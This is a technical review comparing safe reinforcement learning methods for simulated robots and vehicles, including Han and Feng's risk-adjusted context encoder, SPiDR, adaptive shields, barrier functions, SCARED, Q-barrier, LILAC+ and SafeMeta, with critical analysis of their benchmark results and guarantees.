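In PointGoal2, from the Safety Gym benchmark, a small robot drives to a goal among hazard zones and movable objects called vases. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it, and incurs a cost when it hits a vase, pushes one too fast or enters a hazard zone. The limit is an average cost of 10 per episode, so a policy can meet it and still hit a vase in every episode. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* criticises such limits for this reason, and instead learns the probability that the robot never enters an unsafe state.

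In earlier tests of SPiDR, As and colleagues used the same task but varied the robots much less. In the table, × marks a multiplier on the default value and + marks an amount added to it. The motor gear sets how much force a command produces.

| Parameter | SPiDR's own training | SPiDR's own test | New training | Mild test | Medium test | High test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping, driving × | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
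| Damping, turning × | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Motor gear, driving + | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Motor gear, turning + | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| Mass × | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.05 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

The heaviest robot weighed 5% more than the default in SPiDR's own test and twice the default in the new tests. The three test levels are less evenly graded than their names suggest. If masses are uniformly distributed, about 42% of the robots at the mild level are heavier than any in training, compared with 33% at medium and 31% at high. Damping and motors set the high level apart.

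### Rewards and costs in the test environments

Han and Feng compared their method with four others. The nominal policy was trained with only the default parameters, and the robust policy was trained against an adversary that distorted its observations. The other two methods were ordinary domain randomisation and SPiDR.

| Method | PointGoal2: reward | Cost (limit 10) | Platoon: reward | Cost (limit 20) |
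|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and risk adjustment | 49.59 ± 8.52 | 8.86 ± 0.85 | 364.85 ± 160.74 | 16.80 ± 3.33 |
| SPiDR | 43.44 ± 4.14 | 11.20 ± 1.65 | 279.88 ± 200.05 | 18.53 ± 4.15 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.17 ± 10.79 | 35.92 ± 5.45 | 405.28 ± 175.50 | 21.58 ± 4.47 |
| Robust | 12.90 ± 9.32 | 24.07 ± 2.55 | 365.99 ± 181.04 | 27.80 ± 4.00 |
| Nominal | 91.43 ± 7.25 | 29.62 ± 3.73 | 284.44 ± 275.72 | 30.98 ± 3.99 |

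The new method had a lower cost and a higher reward than SPiDR on both tasks. On PointGoal2, it gave up reward to lower the cost, earning little more than half as much as the nominal policy. In the platoon task, domain randomisation earned the most reward and exceeded the cost limit by only 1.58.

Han and Feng don't say whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge. In the platoon, for example, the new method and SPiDR differ in cost by 1.73, which is less than either method's ± value.

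The costs are also averages over 64 environments. The bound in Han and Feng's theory applies to each machine separately, but an average of 8.86 doesn't show how many of the 64 exceeded 10. Han and Feng also don't report the average over the worst episodes, although their cost critic is designed to predict bad outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results show how much that average can differ from the overall one.

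### How much the risk level contributes

Han and Feng also tested versions of the method with parts removed, but only on PointGoal2. They included PEARL, the 2019 method whose encoder they adapted. PEARL has no distributional critics.

| Version | Reward | Cost | Cost per 100 units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, no encoder | 91.43 ± 7.25 | 29.62 ± 3.73 | 32 |
| PEARL | 46.09 ± 5.20 | 10.75 ± 1.91 | 23 |
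| Encoder and distributional critics | 54.21 ± 8.70 | 10.12 ± 1.53 | 19 |
| The same with risk adjustment | 49.59 ± 8.52 | 8.86 ± 0.85 | 18 |

The cost fell by 20.76 from the first row to the last, and 19.50 of that (94%) came before risk adjustment. PEARL alone got within 0.75 of the limit.

Risk adjustment lowered the cost by another 12% and the reward by 9%. The cost per unit of reward therefore hardly changed, and the robot may simply have driven more slowly. The reduction still brought the average cost below the limit.

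The difference of 1.26 between the last two rows could easily be due to chance if the ± values are standard errors, which would give it an uncertainty of about 1.75. If they are standard deviations over ten seeds, the uncertainty is about 0.55 and the difference is probably real. Either way, the encoder version's 10.12 can't be distinguished from the limit of 10, although Han and Feng describe it as a violation. The ten seeds also appear to belong to the test environments. If so, the ± values don't include variation between training runs.

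Two further comparisons would have shown whether the schedule for η is useful. The first is the same policy with a fixed η. In Zhang, Chang and colleagues' tests of earlier rules for boats and drones, the best fixed level did about as well as a changing one. The second is a fixed η without the encoder. Han and Feng argue that risk adjustment can't be tested without the encoder, because the schedule depends on the inferred context. But a cost critic without z also predicts a range of costs, which a program could use to correct actions at a fixed η.

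The other comparison is training with a slightly lower cost limit, such as 9 instead of 10. As and colleagues found that a lower limit was not enough on a real race car. However, the encoder version of the navigation policy exceeded its limit by only 0.12.

### Whether wider randomisation shares the credit

The drop in cost from 29.62 to 10.12 reflects two changes, since the nominal policy trained on one kind of robot without an encoder and the other policy trained on many kinds with one. The domain randomisation policy should separate the two effects, because it trained on varied robots without an encoder. Its cost was 35.92, higher than the nominal policy's, which suggests that varied training did not help by itself. The race car experiment by As and colleagues supports this, because training with a wider range of throttle settings did not make the policy safe.

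The argument works only if both policies trained on the same ranges, and the training results give some reason to doubt that:

| Method on PointGoal2 | Training reward | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 92.98 ± 2.07 | 9.70 ± 0.92 |
| Domain randomisation | 61.20 ± 7.22 | 9.63 ± 1.09 |
| SPiDR | 35.45 ± 3.67 | 9.95 ± 1.00 |
| Context and risk adjustment | 35.17 ± 3.94 | 9.46 ± 0.51 |
| Robust | 30.20 ± 5.57 | 9.76 ± 1.22 |

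At almost the same cost, the policy with the encoder got much less reward in training than the domain randomisation policy. On the same robots it should be able to get at least as much, because it could ignore z and act like a policy without an encoder. Either the domain randomisation policy trained on easier robots, or the encoder made training harder. Han and Feng write that the domain randomisation baseline sampled from "the training distribution". They also say their own method uses much wider ranges than SPiDR did because the encoder lets the policy adapt to them. They don't list the ranges for each baseline.

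Another oddity is that rewards rose in the supposedly harder test environments, by 41% for the new method and 36% for domain randomisation. The test robots may have been easier to drive to the goal, or the training scores may include the random actions that policies take to explore. In the second case, the training and test costs are not directly comparable either. Han and Feng do not discuss the increase.

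A cleaner experiment would train four policies, one for each combination of narrow or wide ranges, with or without an encoder. Even then, part of the benefit would come from using the encoder and wide ranges together, because an encoder needs varied training to learn differences between robots.

### Cost and caution as transitions accumulate

The better evidence for adjusting the risk level is how the cost changed during deployment. Without risk adjustment, the navigation policy's cost started above the limit and fell as the robot recorded more transitions. With risk adjustment, the cost stayed below the limit from the start, while η fell and levelled off at about 0.25.

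This fits the theory, in which a wrong context adds most to the cost when the record is short. The average difference of 1.26 may therefore understate the benefit early on, when the robot most needs protection.

The curves are not a test of the calibration itself. Han and Feng do not compare the extra cost at each stage with the amount their formula predicts, so a cruder schedule, such as a high η for a fixed time followed by 0.25, might have done as well.

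Costs generally rose and rewards fell as the shift increased from mild to high, but the new method's average cost stayed below 10 at all three levels. The result at the high level is the most informative because almost none of the robots tested at that level meet the conditions of the proof.

### The platoon results

In the platoon, the policies differed in cost before anything about the car changed.

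| Method | Training cost | Test cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and risk adjustment | 14.00 ± 1.27 | 16.80 ± 3.33 | 2.80 |
| SPiDR | 15.55 ± 1.88 | 18.53 ± 4.15 | 2.98 |
| Domain randomisation | 15.38 ± 1.41 | 21.58 ± 4.47 | 6.20 |
| Robust | 21.03 ± 1.72 | 27.80 ± 4.00 | 6.77 |
| Nominal | 19.27 ± 0.94 | 30.98 ± 3.99 | 11.71 |

Cost rose by almost the same amount for the new method and SPiDR in the transfer. The new method beat SPiDR by 1.73 in the test, but it already led by 1.55 in training. The comparison with domain randomisation is more informative, because its cost rose by more than twice as much from a similar starting point.

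The new method also began the test with a slack of 6. Its policy might have stayed below 20 without risk adjustment, but Han and Feng did not run that version on the platoon.

The robust policy is a weak comparison. Han and Feng write that all methods met their limits in training, but the robust policy exceeded the limit of 20, so its result does not show a safe policy becoming unsafe. It was also trained to handle distorted sensor readings, while the test changed the car and the road. A policy trained against the worst brakes and tyres would be a more relevant comparison.

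Practically every test car had weaker brakes than any car in training, which made the test demanding, but the difference was always in the same direction, which made it easier. An encoder that estimated the weakest brakes seen in training for every car would have been as close as the training range allows, without distinguishing between any two test cars. A test with both weak and strong brakes would show whether the encoder can tell cars apart.

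The roads were not very slippery either. The simulator's default friction coefficient is 2.0, so even the lowest multiplier, 0.3, gives 0.6. At that friction, tyres can slow a car at about 5.9 m/s². The weakest brakes slow a car of default mass at only 3.6 m/s², so they would limit its deceleration before the road did. The results therefore provide little evidence about ice.

The car did its main job of smoothing out speed changes well. Han and Feng measure this as the ratio of the car's speed variation to that of the car in front. The ratio was 0.47 with the new method and 0.92 with the formula that represents human drivers, and the car used 29% less fuel with the new method than with the formula. SPiDR also reached 0.47, and the other three methods were between 0.50 and 0.60, so most of the smoothing came from reinforcement learning in general.

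### The comparison with SPiDR

Wider parameter ranges make the predictions of SPiDR's simulators differ more, which raises its penalty on the cost. If the next state changes in proportion to a parameter, doubling that parameter's range quadruples the variance and hence the penalty. A penalty weight that suits narrow ranges can then make the policy far too cautious. Han and Feng acknowledge that the penalty can hinder learning when the ranges are wide, and report that SPiDR's robot sometimes stopped completely to avoid costs.

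An engineer would normally respond by lowering the weight, which As and colleagues did on their real machines. Han and Feng do not state which weight they used or how they chose it, so the cost of 11.20 comes from a single unknown setting. SPiDR met the limit on PointGoal2 in its own, narrower test. A fair comparison would run SPiDR with several weights and compare the two methods' rewards at equal cost.

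SPiDR has also been tested on a physical race car and a four-legged robot, while the new method has not been tested on hardware. SPiDR can act without first collecting transitions from the new machine, whereas the new method has to start from a guess at z.

### Computing time

On a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-12900KF processor and an RTX 3090 graphics card, the calculations for each 50-millisecond control step of the platoon took:

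| Part | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Policy | 0.03 ms |
| Encoder, with 128 transitions | 0.08 ms |
| Choice of η | 0.14 ms |
| Action correction, five rounds | 3.51 ms |

The total is under 4 milliseconds, and nearly all of it is spent correcting the action, because each round evaluates the critics several times. A car's onboard computer may be much slower than this desktop. If it were ten times slower, five rounds would still fit in the control step with about 12 milliseconds to spare, but fifteen would take almost twice the available time.

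### Replications and hardware tests

Han and Feng presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the results or tested it on hardware, and the method's project page shows only the two simulated tasks.

The environment also stayed the same throughout each test, so there is no result for a car that drives from a dry road onto a wet one. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* later tested a different method on simulated highways, intersections and racetracks. The method substantially reduced collisions, but conditions such as traffic density changed only between episodes.

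*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* describes a way to check a new policy before it takes any action on a real machine. The machine first runs an older policy known to be safe. The check then estimates the new policy's cost from recordings of those runs, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one. If the old policy brakes hard in 10% of similar situations and the new one would do so in 20%, the costs that follow hard braking count double. The new policy passes only if an upper bound on its cost is within the limit.

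Engineers would have to add some random variation to the actions of Han and Feng's policy before using this check, which would then apply to the modified policy. Without that variation, their policy always takes the same action for a given state, context and risk level, and that exact throttle or brake setting would almost never occur in the older policy's recordings.

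## Action filters and constrained updates as alternatives

Han and Feng's method changes how pessimistically a car evaluates its actions. An *action filter* instead checks each action just before the machine carries it out and replaces any that look unsafe. Other methods limit how much unsafe behavior the policy may accumulate, or enforce such a limit at every update of its weights. Several of these methods also infer hidden properties from experience, so they too must handle wrong inferences.

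### Predicting the next state before acting

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a filter that adapts to the machine. It uses a *function encoder*, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The functions g are neural networks, trained on 1,000 simulated episodes and then frozen. On a new machine, only the weights b change, and a least-squares fit finds the values that best reproduce recent transitions. The policy receives these weights as its context in place of z.

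Suppose the program predicts the loss of speed, and one function is the braking command times the step length of 0.05 seconds. That function's weight is then the car's deceleration at full braking. If commands of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 slow the car by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.18 m/s, the fitted weight is 3.6 m/s², which matches the weakest brakes in the platoon test.

The filter, which Kwon and colleagues call a shield, then works in five steps:

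1. If the robot is too far from every hazard to reach one in a single step, it carries out the policy's action unchanged.
2. Otherwise the policy draws several candidate actions.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. The program computes a safety score, which is the predicted clearance from the nearest hazard minus a margin for prediction error.
5. The robot carries out one of the candidates with the highest positive scores, chosen at random. If no score is positive, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

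The margin is 2LΓ, where Γ is a bound on the prediction error, L is the rate at which clearance changes with position, and the factor of two covers errors in the positions of both robot and hazard. Conformal prediction sets Γ from recorded errors. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate δ of 2%, Γ is the 98th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts Γ as new errors arrive.

For example, the predicted clearances of three candidates might be 30, 12 and 5 centimetres. With L = 1 and Γ = 4 centimetres, their scores are 22, 4 and −3, so the shield rejects the third. If the robot starts to slip and Γ grows to 10 centimetres, the scores are 10, −8 and −15, and only the first candidate passes. The scores do not account for reward, so near a hazard the shield may choose a slow or roundabout action.

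Kwon and colleagues also change the training, penalising an action by the share of the policy's expected future cost that comes from similar actions. This share stays between 0 and 1 whatever the units of cost.

### What the shield guarantees

If each step costs either 0 or 1, the long-run share of costly steps is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, the bound is 6.9%. Even if a safe action always exists, the bound allows 20 costly steps in every thousand. It therefore can't confirm the cost limit of zero that Kwon and colleagues used in training.

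The theorem assumes that prediction errors stay below Γ with probability 1 − δ. The procedure behind the proof uses the first 100 steps of each episode only to collect errors, and the shield does not yet use the calibrated margin during those steps. For the platoon car, that would be the first five seconds.

A short look-ahead is a bigger problem for a car. Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps, because errors build up over longer predictions. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 2.5 metres in two platoon steps, but the car with the weakest brakes needs about 87 metres to stop. By the time the prediction shows a collision, no safe action is left. The measure of clearance would have to include the stopping distance, which depends on the brakes.

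The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks each, with gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. The out-of-range tests used multipliers of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles. The shield with the modified training balanced reward and cost better than six other safe methods, even though those received the true parameters. Two of the six also kept costs low but earned less reward. Each method was trained three times, and none was tested on hardware. The shield intervened in 7 to 29% of steps and, together with the modified training, increased computing time by 5 to 45%.

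### Barrier functions that loosen and tighten

Barrier functions make a filter act earlier. A *barrier function* h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the filter limits how fast it may shrink:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) h(present state)

With λ = 0.1, a value of 10 may fall to 9 and then to 8.1, but it never reaches zero. Braking changes a car's speed before it changes the gap, so *high-order* barrier functions also account for closing speed.

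Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, combine barrier functions with CVaR for a simulated car at junctions without traffic lights. Five critics predict the distribution of future reward, and training maximises the average of the worst quarter. The disagreement between the critics' worst-quarter averages measures epistemic uncertainty, and the spread within each worst quarter measures aleatoric uncertainty. Together they give a total uncertainty σ, which changes the barrier condition to

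predicted h(next state) + ŵ + t(σ) ≥ (1 − λ) h(present state)

Here ŵ is a learned correction for errors in the vehicle model. The tolerance t is positive when σ is below its 95th percentile and negative above it, and t falls twice as fast once σ passes its 97.5th percentile. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the condition for every nearby vehicle and road edge.

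The positive tolerance weakens the barrier's guarantee. With λ = 0.1 and t = 0.5, repeated steps can bring h down to −0.5/0.1 = −5, well inside the unsafe region, without violating the condition. This tolerance applies in the 95% of situations where the car's critics' uncertainty is lowest.

The table shows the benefit of the tolerance in a left turn through denser traffic than in training. The Unrolling Safety Layer is an earlier method that corrects actions using a cost critic.

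| Method | Reached destination | Got stuck | Collision or rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 81.6% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| Li and colleagues, no barrier | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| Barrier adjusted by uncertainty | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

The adjusted barrier halved violations compared with no barrier. The fixed barrier had even fewer, but mainly because the car hardly moved. Li and colleagues chose the fixed barrier's settings to minimise violations, which favours a car that stands still, and they don't report results for a looser one.

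The car uses only the present state and does not infer hidden parameters, so weak brakes would not raise σ while it is cruising. All the tests were in simulation.

### Spending a budget over an episode

Unlike the shield and the barrier, Moeini and colleagues' in-context method SCARED keeps track of the cost already incurred, because its frozen policy receives the remaining budget as an input.

Training adjusts the penalty on cost according to the episode that most exceeds its cost budget. Moeini and colleagues prove that if training settles at a fixed point, the policy earns the most reward possible while keeping the expected cost of every episode within budget. They do not prove that training reaches one, and it can only measure costs in the training environments.

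To test SCARED outside that range, they placed obstacles and goals mostly near the centre of a map in training and mostly near its edge in the test. On a 9-by-9 grid, a cell four squares from the centre was about a seventh as likely as the central cell to contain an obstacle in training, and about seven times as likely in the test. The robot could not see obstacles and had to remember where it had incurred costs. SCARED's reward rose from one episode to the next, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The robot's physics stayed the same, so this is only indirect evidence about changes in brakes or friction.

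A frozen policy can still choose an action that is likely to exceed the remaining budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a check to SCARED. Four critics predict the future cost of each candidate action from a latent context, and the program uses the highest prediction, Q. With remaining budget B, each sampled candidate gets the weight

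e^(−max(0, Q − B))

If the budget B is 5 and three actions have predicted costs of 4, 6 and 8, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. The robot picks the first action about 71% of the time and one of the two over-budget actions about 29%. A version that rejects over-budget actions outright performed similarly in most tests.

Unlike Han and Feng's correction, this rule takes past costs into account. In the earlier example of a car that has used 15 of its limit of 20, the Q-barrier compares the predicted further cost of 19 with the remaining 5 and gives the action a weight below one in a million.

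| Test | SCARED: reward | Cost | With Q-barrier: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, obstacles moved to the edge | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Ant robot, new target speeds | 247.8 | 1.34 | 324.4 | 0.34 |
| Cheetah robot, new target speeds | 252.8 | 1.84 | 154.3 | 0.35 |

The new target speeds were within the training range. In two further navigation tasks outside that range, the Q-barrier had higher costs than SCARED in the first one or two episodes and lower costs later. Averaged over all episodes and budgets, it lowered the cost in these tasks by only 1 to 2%. Its objective limits only the average cost over all episodes, so early episodes can have high costs. The expected costs of 14, 8 and 5 from the earlier example would meet this limit, although the first exceeds SCARED's limit of 10.

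Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound for a single episode. If the first predicted cost fits the budget, the excess is at most the sum over all steps of

selection gap + critic error + L_Q · prediction error

The selection gap is the chosen action's predicted cost minus the lowest predicted cost available, and L_Q is the critics' sensitivity to errors in the context. On the grid, multiplying the measured sensitivity of 229 by the prediction error of 0.0025 gives about 0.6 per step. Over 30 steps, this term alone adds about 17, which exceeds the largest tested budget of 15, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much there.

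Kwon and colleagues suggest that the cheetah became overcautious because its prediction error was the largest of the five tasks. But its critics were the least sensitive to such errors, and the product of error and sensitivity was the smallest, so the cause remains unclear.

### Changes that outpace adaptation

LILAC+, by Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tightens its constraints before conditions change. It adds safety to an idea from *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020), which uses a latent variable to forecast a changing environment. The program computes

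ρ = required speed of adaptation / achievable speed of adaptation

The required speed is the forecast change in context divided by the number of steps until it happens. The achievable speed comes from the largest recent change that the system handled without an emergency action. If traffic density is forecast to rise by 0.6 in ten steps and the system can handle 0.04 per step, the ratio of required to achievable speed is ρ = 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and the system becomes more cautious.

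LILAC+ combines three constraints. One adapts distances and speeds to present and forecast traffic, another tightens them when ρ exceeds 1, and the last divides the remaining budget B over the remaining N steps:

permitted cost per step = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the forecast risk, and α and β are fixed weights. With B = 6, N = 100, α = 1, R = 0.5, β = 2 and ρ = 1.5, the permitted cost falls from 0.06 to 0.024. If at least one action satisfies all three constraints, the filter guarantees that the car takes such an action. This makes the step safe only if the constraints fit the real conditions.

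In a simulated highway merge, violations fell from 165.10 without constraints to 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with LILAC+. Fixed constraints alone achieved 98% of LILAC+'s reduction. LILAC+ earned 8% less reward than fixed constraints. It also kept less clearance from other cars, so it did not have fewer violations simply because it stayed further away.

However, the program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test what happens when a car infers them wrongly. The conditions also did not include the car's own brakes and tyres.

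### Constraining every update

Siyuan Xu and Minghui Zhu's SafeMeta (2025) adapts by changing the policy's weights, as MAML does. Moeini and colleagues describe it as using a closed-form update, a formula that directly gives the next policy under the safety constraint. The aim is *anytime safety*, meaning that every policy used during adaptation meets the constraint, not just the final one.

An update can protect only the runs that follow it. As with MAML, the safety of the first run depends on the starting policy.

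Moeini and colleagues found that SafeMeta earned high rewards in the running tasks but did not reduce violations. In the Q-barrier tests, its average cost on the cheetah task was about 6, against a budget of 1. The same research group developed the competing methods, though it did tune SafeMeta's settings. SafeMeta was also at a disadvantage in the navigation tasks because it did not remember obstacles between episodes, but this can't explain the cheetah result, since that task has no hidden obstacles.

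### Requirements, guarantees and wrong inferences

| Method | What it needs in advance | What the guarantee covers, if its assumptions hold | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng's risk level | Simulated environments that include the real one | Average cost of an episode | 9% less reward than without risk adjustment |
| Adaptive shield | A formula for clearance and recordings for the function encoder | Long-run share of costly steps | Up to 45% more computing time |
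| SCARED | Varied training environments | Average cost of each episode | Less reward at smaller budgets |
| Q-barrier | SCARED's training plus cost critics | Excess over the budget, up to a sum of errors | Reward up in four tasks, down 39% in one |
| LILAC+ | Rules for setting constraints and a forecast | Each step meets the current constraints | 8% less reward than fixed constraints |
| SafeMeta | A safe starting policy | Every policy used during adaptation | Depends on the task |

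The performance figures come from different tasks and comparisons, so they do not rank the methods.

A wrong inference also affects the two methods differently. Han and Feng's schedule lowers η as transitions accumulate, whether or not z is right. The adaptive shield compares each prediction with what happened, so it can detect an error and widen its margin, but only once the error has affected a prediction. After a hundred cruising steps, its margin may be tiny even if it predicts that full braking gives 9 m/s² and the real brakes give 3.6. The first full braking step then leaves the car 0.27 m/s faster than predicted, and the margin grows only afterwards.

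SCARED and the Q-barrier have a different safeguard, a remaining budget that depends on measured costs. If a wrongly inferred context causes many small costs, the budget shrinks and the policy becomes more cautious. This does not help if the first mistake is a serious crash. SafeMeta doesn't infer a context, but it needs new runs before it can correct a dangerous policy.

Some of these safeguards could be combined. The Q-barrier already runs on top of SCARED, and Kwon and colleagues used the adaptive shield with policies from two different training algorithms. Han and Feng's action correction could use the remaining budget instead of the full limit, if the critic's predictions and the budget count costs the same way. The shield's prediction errors could also be used to raise η again when the road turns icy.

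An action filter could also check the corrected action just before the car carries it out. The cost critic would then have to learn from driving with the filter on, because otherwise it would make predictions for actions the car no longer takes. The encoder would need this data too, because a filter that prevents hard braking also removes the transitions that show how the brakes behave.
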